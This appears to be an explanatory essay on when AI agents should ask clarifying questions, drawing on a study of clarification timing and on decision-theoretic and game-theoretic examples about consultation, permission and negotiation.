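The first steps of a long task are often the same under every interpretation of the request. An agent asked to export data must first find it, whatever file format the person wants. Asking about the format can't improve that first step, so the question looks worthless. But if the agent doesn't ask, it may have built everything around the wrong format by the time the format matters.

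*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses value. The researchers used 84 tasks from LHAW, the collection that Pu and colleagues made by deleting details from instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, a message from the user supplied the missing detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions that the same model usually needed with full instructions. The researchers also ran each task with full instructions from the start, and with the detail missing throughout. They ran each combination three times, for a total of more than 6,000 runs with four models. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

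The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The instructions left out what to produce in the "goal" cases, where to find the data in the "input" cases, and a rule to follow in the "constraint" cases.

| Tasks and missing detail | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
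| Tool use, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| Office work, goal | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Office work, input | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |

In tool-use tasks, supplying a missing goal helped little unless it was done almost at once. In one task, the user wanted a file to open in a spreadsheet, but the models chose JSON, a format meant for programs, instead of CSV. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By the 90 percent mark, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

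Clarifying after the middle of a task can still work better than never clarifying, although Gulati and colleagues conclude that it does worse. In their own code repair results, a detail that arrived after 90 percent of the usual actions raised success by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with never supplying it. An agent can usually rewrite code, which may be why late answers kept more of their value there. The agents rarely succeeded at the office work even with full instructions, so those results are weak evidence about timing. The samples are also small. The goal figures for tool use come from 18 task-model pairs, so one pair changes the result by more than 5 points.

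Delay also wasted work. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that didn't appear in fully informed runs rose from 0 percent when the detail arrived early to 22 percent when it arrived late. In tool use, it rose from 38 to 53 percent. These are upper limits on the waste, because some of the extra actions were useful exploration. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may find it by looking through the database and then no longer need to ask.

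In a separate test, three of the models could ask questions during office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Sonnet but completed fewer of its sessions, 3 percent compared with 11 percent, though the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the questions.

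An agent can wait to ask while its next step is best under every reading and leaves all later choices open, because waiting does no harm and the agent may find the answer itself. It should settle the question before the first step that suits only some readings and would be hard to undo. That step often comes near the beginning if the goal is missing, but may come much later if a file name is missing.

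### Being consulted

Suppose an agent is 99.9 percent sure that a woman would approve an email to her customers. Asking her would almost never change the wording or the decision to send it. She may still want the agent to ask, because the email goes out in her name and she will have to answer for it.

People value some information that won't change what they do. In *Paying for confidence* (Eliaz and Schotter, 2010), people facing a risky decision paid for information that wouldn't change their choice. But they were buying information for themselves, not giving it to someone else as a person does when answering an agent's question. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a user study of how clarifying questions affect people, is closer to an assistant's situation. However, it used questions whose answers could affect the recommendation, so it doesn't test whether people like being consulted when their answer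 changes nothing.

A designer can include the user's wish to be consulted in the agent's utility function. Sending an email with her approval might score 10, and sending it without her approval might score 6. Asking is worth about 4 points even if she is certain to agree. The agent can weigh those points against the disturbance, so it won't wake her at three in the morning about something trivial. But somebody has to choose the number of points, and a large enough expected benefit from acting without approval will always outweigh them. An agent that overestimates that benefit will act without permission in just the cases where she would most want to be asked.

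The alternative is a rule outside the utility function that forbids the agent to send the email without her approval. The zero-value theorem then doesn't apply in its usual form, because it assumes that the same actions are available before and after the answer, and here a "yes" makes a new action available. If sending scores 10 and not sending scores 0, asking is worth almost 10, even though the agent is almost certain she will say yes.

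A rule seems better where the person has authority over the action, as with her money, her private data, or messages in her name. Mild preferences, such as liking to hear about changes to the calendar, fit better in the utility function, because weighing them slightly wrong does no serious harm. Rules also have drawbacks. If the disk is about to fill while she is asleep, an agent that needs approval for every deletion can't free any space. And if she has to approve fifty actions a day, she will start approving them without reading them. She can avoid both problems by giving standing permission for routine actions and for defined emergencies.

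An agent may also have reasons not to ask, however useful the answer would be. Dong and colleagues point out that a question may draw out sensitive facts, such as medical symptoms, and that users should be able to decline a question or tell the agent to go ahead without asking.

### When other people react to what the agent knows

In a game, where each side's result depends on what the others do, knowing more can leave a player worse off. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games in which moving first is an advantage, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second player.

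Suppose two ice-cream sellers each order either a large or a small stock for a fair. If both order large, each earns 0. If both order small, each earns 3. If their orders differ, the one with the large stock earns 4 and the other earns 1. When neither can see the other's order, one stable outcome is that each orders large half the time, and each earns 2 on average. Now suppose the second seller's agent can see the first order before placing its own, and the first seller knows this. The first seller orders large, so the agent's best reply is to order small, and the second seller earns only 1.

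If the agent could secretly see the first seller's order, it would gain. The first seller would still order large half the time, and the agent would always choose the other size, for an average of 2.5. So the harm comes from how the first seller reacts to knowing that the agent will see the order. The single-agent theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that finding something out doesn't change the situation.

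Being able to ask a clarifying question seldom hurts the person an agent works for, because the two usually want the same thing. It can hurt her when the agent negotiates with others on her behalf. If the agent can spend up to £8,000 on a used car, a seller who knows that it can't reach her has no reason to hold out for £8,500. But if the agent can ask her for a higher limit, the seller may insist that it does. The agent should therefore consider how the seller will react when deciding whether to ask, and should ask her privately before the negotiation begins or not at all.

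### Asking, searching or acting

An agent can't be certain it has listed every reading of a request, so if a possible missing reading were enough to justify a question, the agent would never stop asking. It should first look for more readings in ways that don't burden the person, such as checking her files and earlier requests or consulting a second model. If a missed reading could lead to serious, irreversible harm, an open question about her purpose is worth the interruption. Otherwise the agent can act and state its assumption, for example "Both tables use the corrected figures." If the manager wanted the original figures, she will see the mistake at once.

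Stating an assumption or relying on the user to correct the result protects her only if she notices the mistake before it does damage. If the agent can take a reversible action, such as archiving backups instead of deleting them or saving an email as a draft instead of sending it, she has more time to notice.

When facts matter only in combination, the agent should improve its calculation before it considers asking. If it values the two answers about customer numbers as a pair, it will see that asking both questions is worthwhile, or that one question to head office would be enough. When an answer matters for later decisions, or the task is long, the agent should likewise plan for the steps still to come, which will often mean asking later. Permission is different, because the agent can't get it from a better model of the woman. Even if it can reliably predict that she would approve the email,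 it has to ask her, unless she has already given it permission to send emails of that kind.
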